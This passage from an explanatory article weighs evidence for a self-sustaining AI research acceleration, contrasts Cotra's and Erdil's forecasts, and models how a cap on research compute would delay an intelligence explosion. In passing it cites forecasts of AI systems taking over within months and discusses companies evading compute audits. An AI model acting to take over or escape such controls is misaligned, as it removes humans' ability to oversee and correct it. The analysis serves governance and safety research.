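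They compare this with a rough estimate for Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up. That works out to 9% per point, compounded, so even if the staff were right, the loop was too weak on average over the period.

The result is sensitive to the rate of software progress. If software had improved 10× a year with the same research inputs, returns to research would be 2.1 and each point would need to add only about 7%, so 9% would be enough. At Forethought's fixed-compute rate of 1.9× a year, each point would need to add about 26%. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that inputs are now growing faster than the calculation assumes.

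The average may also hide a recent change, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 4× in the spring and 12× in October. If the ECI rose 7 points in between, its usual rate, the speed-up grew by about 16% per point, just above the requirement. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast, it grew by only 8% per point. These calculations also treat faster labour as an increase in every kind of research effort. Giving labour a weight of 0.55 cuts the 16% to 9%. The November evidence therefore suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration is closer, but it doesn't show that one has begun.

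Even a real acceleration could be temporary. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that one's compute to almost nothing would nearly double overall efficiency, and then the gains would stop. AI might also get much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while improving more slowly at work that is harder to check. AI could then cross a threshold for cyberattacks long before it automated most jobs.

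### Within a year, or 2040?

Cotra wrote in November 2026 that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". That could happen if progress is now twice as fast as before, and the pace doubles again after each further amount of progress that used to take a year. The next such amount would take six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and so on in an infinite series that adds up to one year.

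The researcher Ege Erdil gave a very different forecast in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November. He estimated a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

The two forecasts describe different events. Full automation requires AI to do a much wider range of work than AI research, and firms could take years to adopt it. Cotra's forecast is also a conditional extrapolation, while Erdil's is a probability. But these differences can't explain the whole gap, because a 20% probability before 2029 is low for anyone who thinks the current acceleration will probably compound.

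Compute bottlenecks probably explain much of the difference in forecast dates. Erdil co-wrote an Epoch AI essay that used an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, under which unlimited AI labour makes software progress at most about five times faster. Suppose that ceiling is right and r is 1.2. If the ceiling rises as efficiency gains free up chips for experiments, as Davidson argues, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about nine months. If the ceiling stays fixed, the first tenfold gain takes 15 months and the thousandfold gain takes about 70 years, so developers would need more chips to reach the threshold sooner.

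Changing that assumption alone turns a forecast like Cotra's into one like Erdil's. Anthropic's data do little to show which assumption is right, because the whole measured speed-up fits under a fivefold ceiling. Cotra's forecast also requires AI labour to keep growing fast enough to offset the easiest ideas being used up, while Erdil's assumptions have to hold over a much longer period, during which AI may find cheaper ways to run experiments.

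Other forecasters fall between the two or close to Cotra. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey from August 2025, before the 2026 evidence was available, that asked how likely growth in effective compute was to triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events.

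### What a cap on research compute would buy

If compute limits progress, restricting it should delay dangerous capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, have an independent auditor check the figures, and move compute away from research that makes models more capable. In its example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities R&D, which includes experiments, training and the AI agents that assist with both. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

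Reducing the share from 64% to 15% cuts the compute for this work by a factor of 4.3. A simple check is to treat the capped company as the follower in the formula for how far a follower trails a leader, assuming that the company's total compute keeps growing as before.

| What drives progress | Delay from the cap |
|---|---|
| Compute alone, or compute that also determines software progress | 11 months |
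| Compute at 5× a year and software at 3×, with software unaffected by the cap | 6 months |
| The same, after AI has doubled software's log growth | 5 months |

Larsen and Dean's estimate is close to the result when compute drives all progress. If software progress doesn't depend on R&D compute, the delay from the cap is about half as long, and all of it comes from smaller training runs. The delay would be shorter still if developers could reach the threshold with techniques that need little training compute, such as those OpenAI used for its first reasoning models.

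During an explosion, however, a cap could have a larger effect, because AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments. Suppose the explosion would take six months without a cap. With Greenblatt's exponents, cutting only the compute for experiments by a factor of 4.3 would roughly halve the speed of software progress and add between five and six months. Also cutting the AI workforce by the same factor would slow progress 4.3-fold and add about 20 months. A cap could therefore work even if labour is the main limit, provided it covers the chips that the AI researchers run on.

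The length of the delay also depends on whether companies comply with the cap. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could limit errors to about 6%, even if companies tried to evade it. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that hid the full amount would have 21% for capabilities R&D instead of 15%. If compute is the only driver of progress, this would shorten the 11-month delay by about two and a half months.

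Larsen and Dean think even a full year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. Their plan would also send much of the freed compute to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51% in one example. Safeguards would get more compute too, but larger inference budgets would let some users get more out of existing models.
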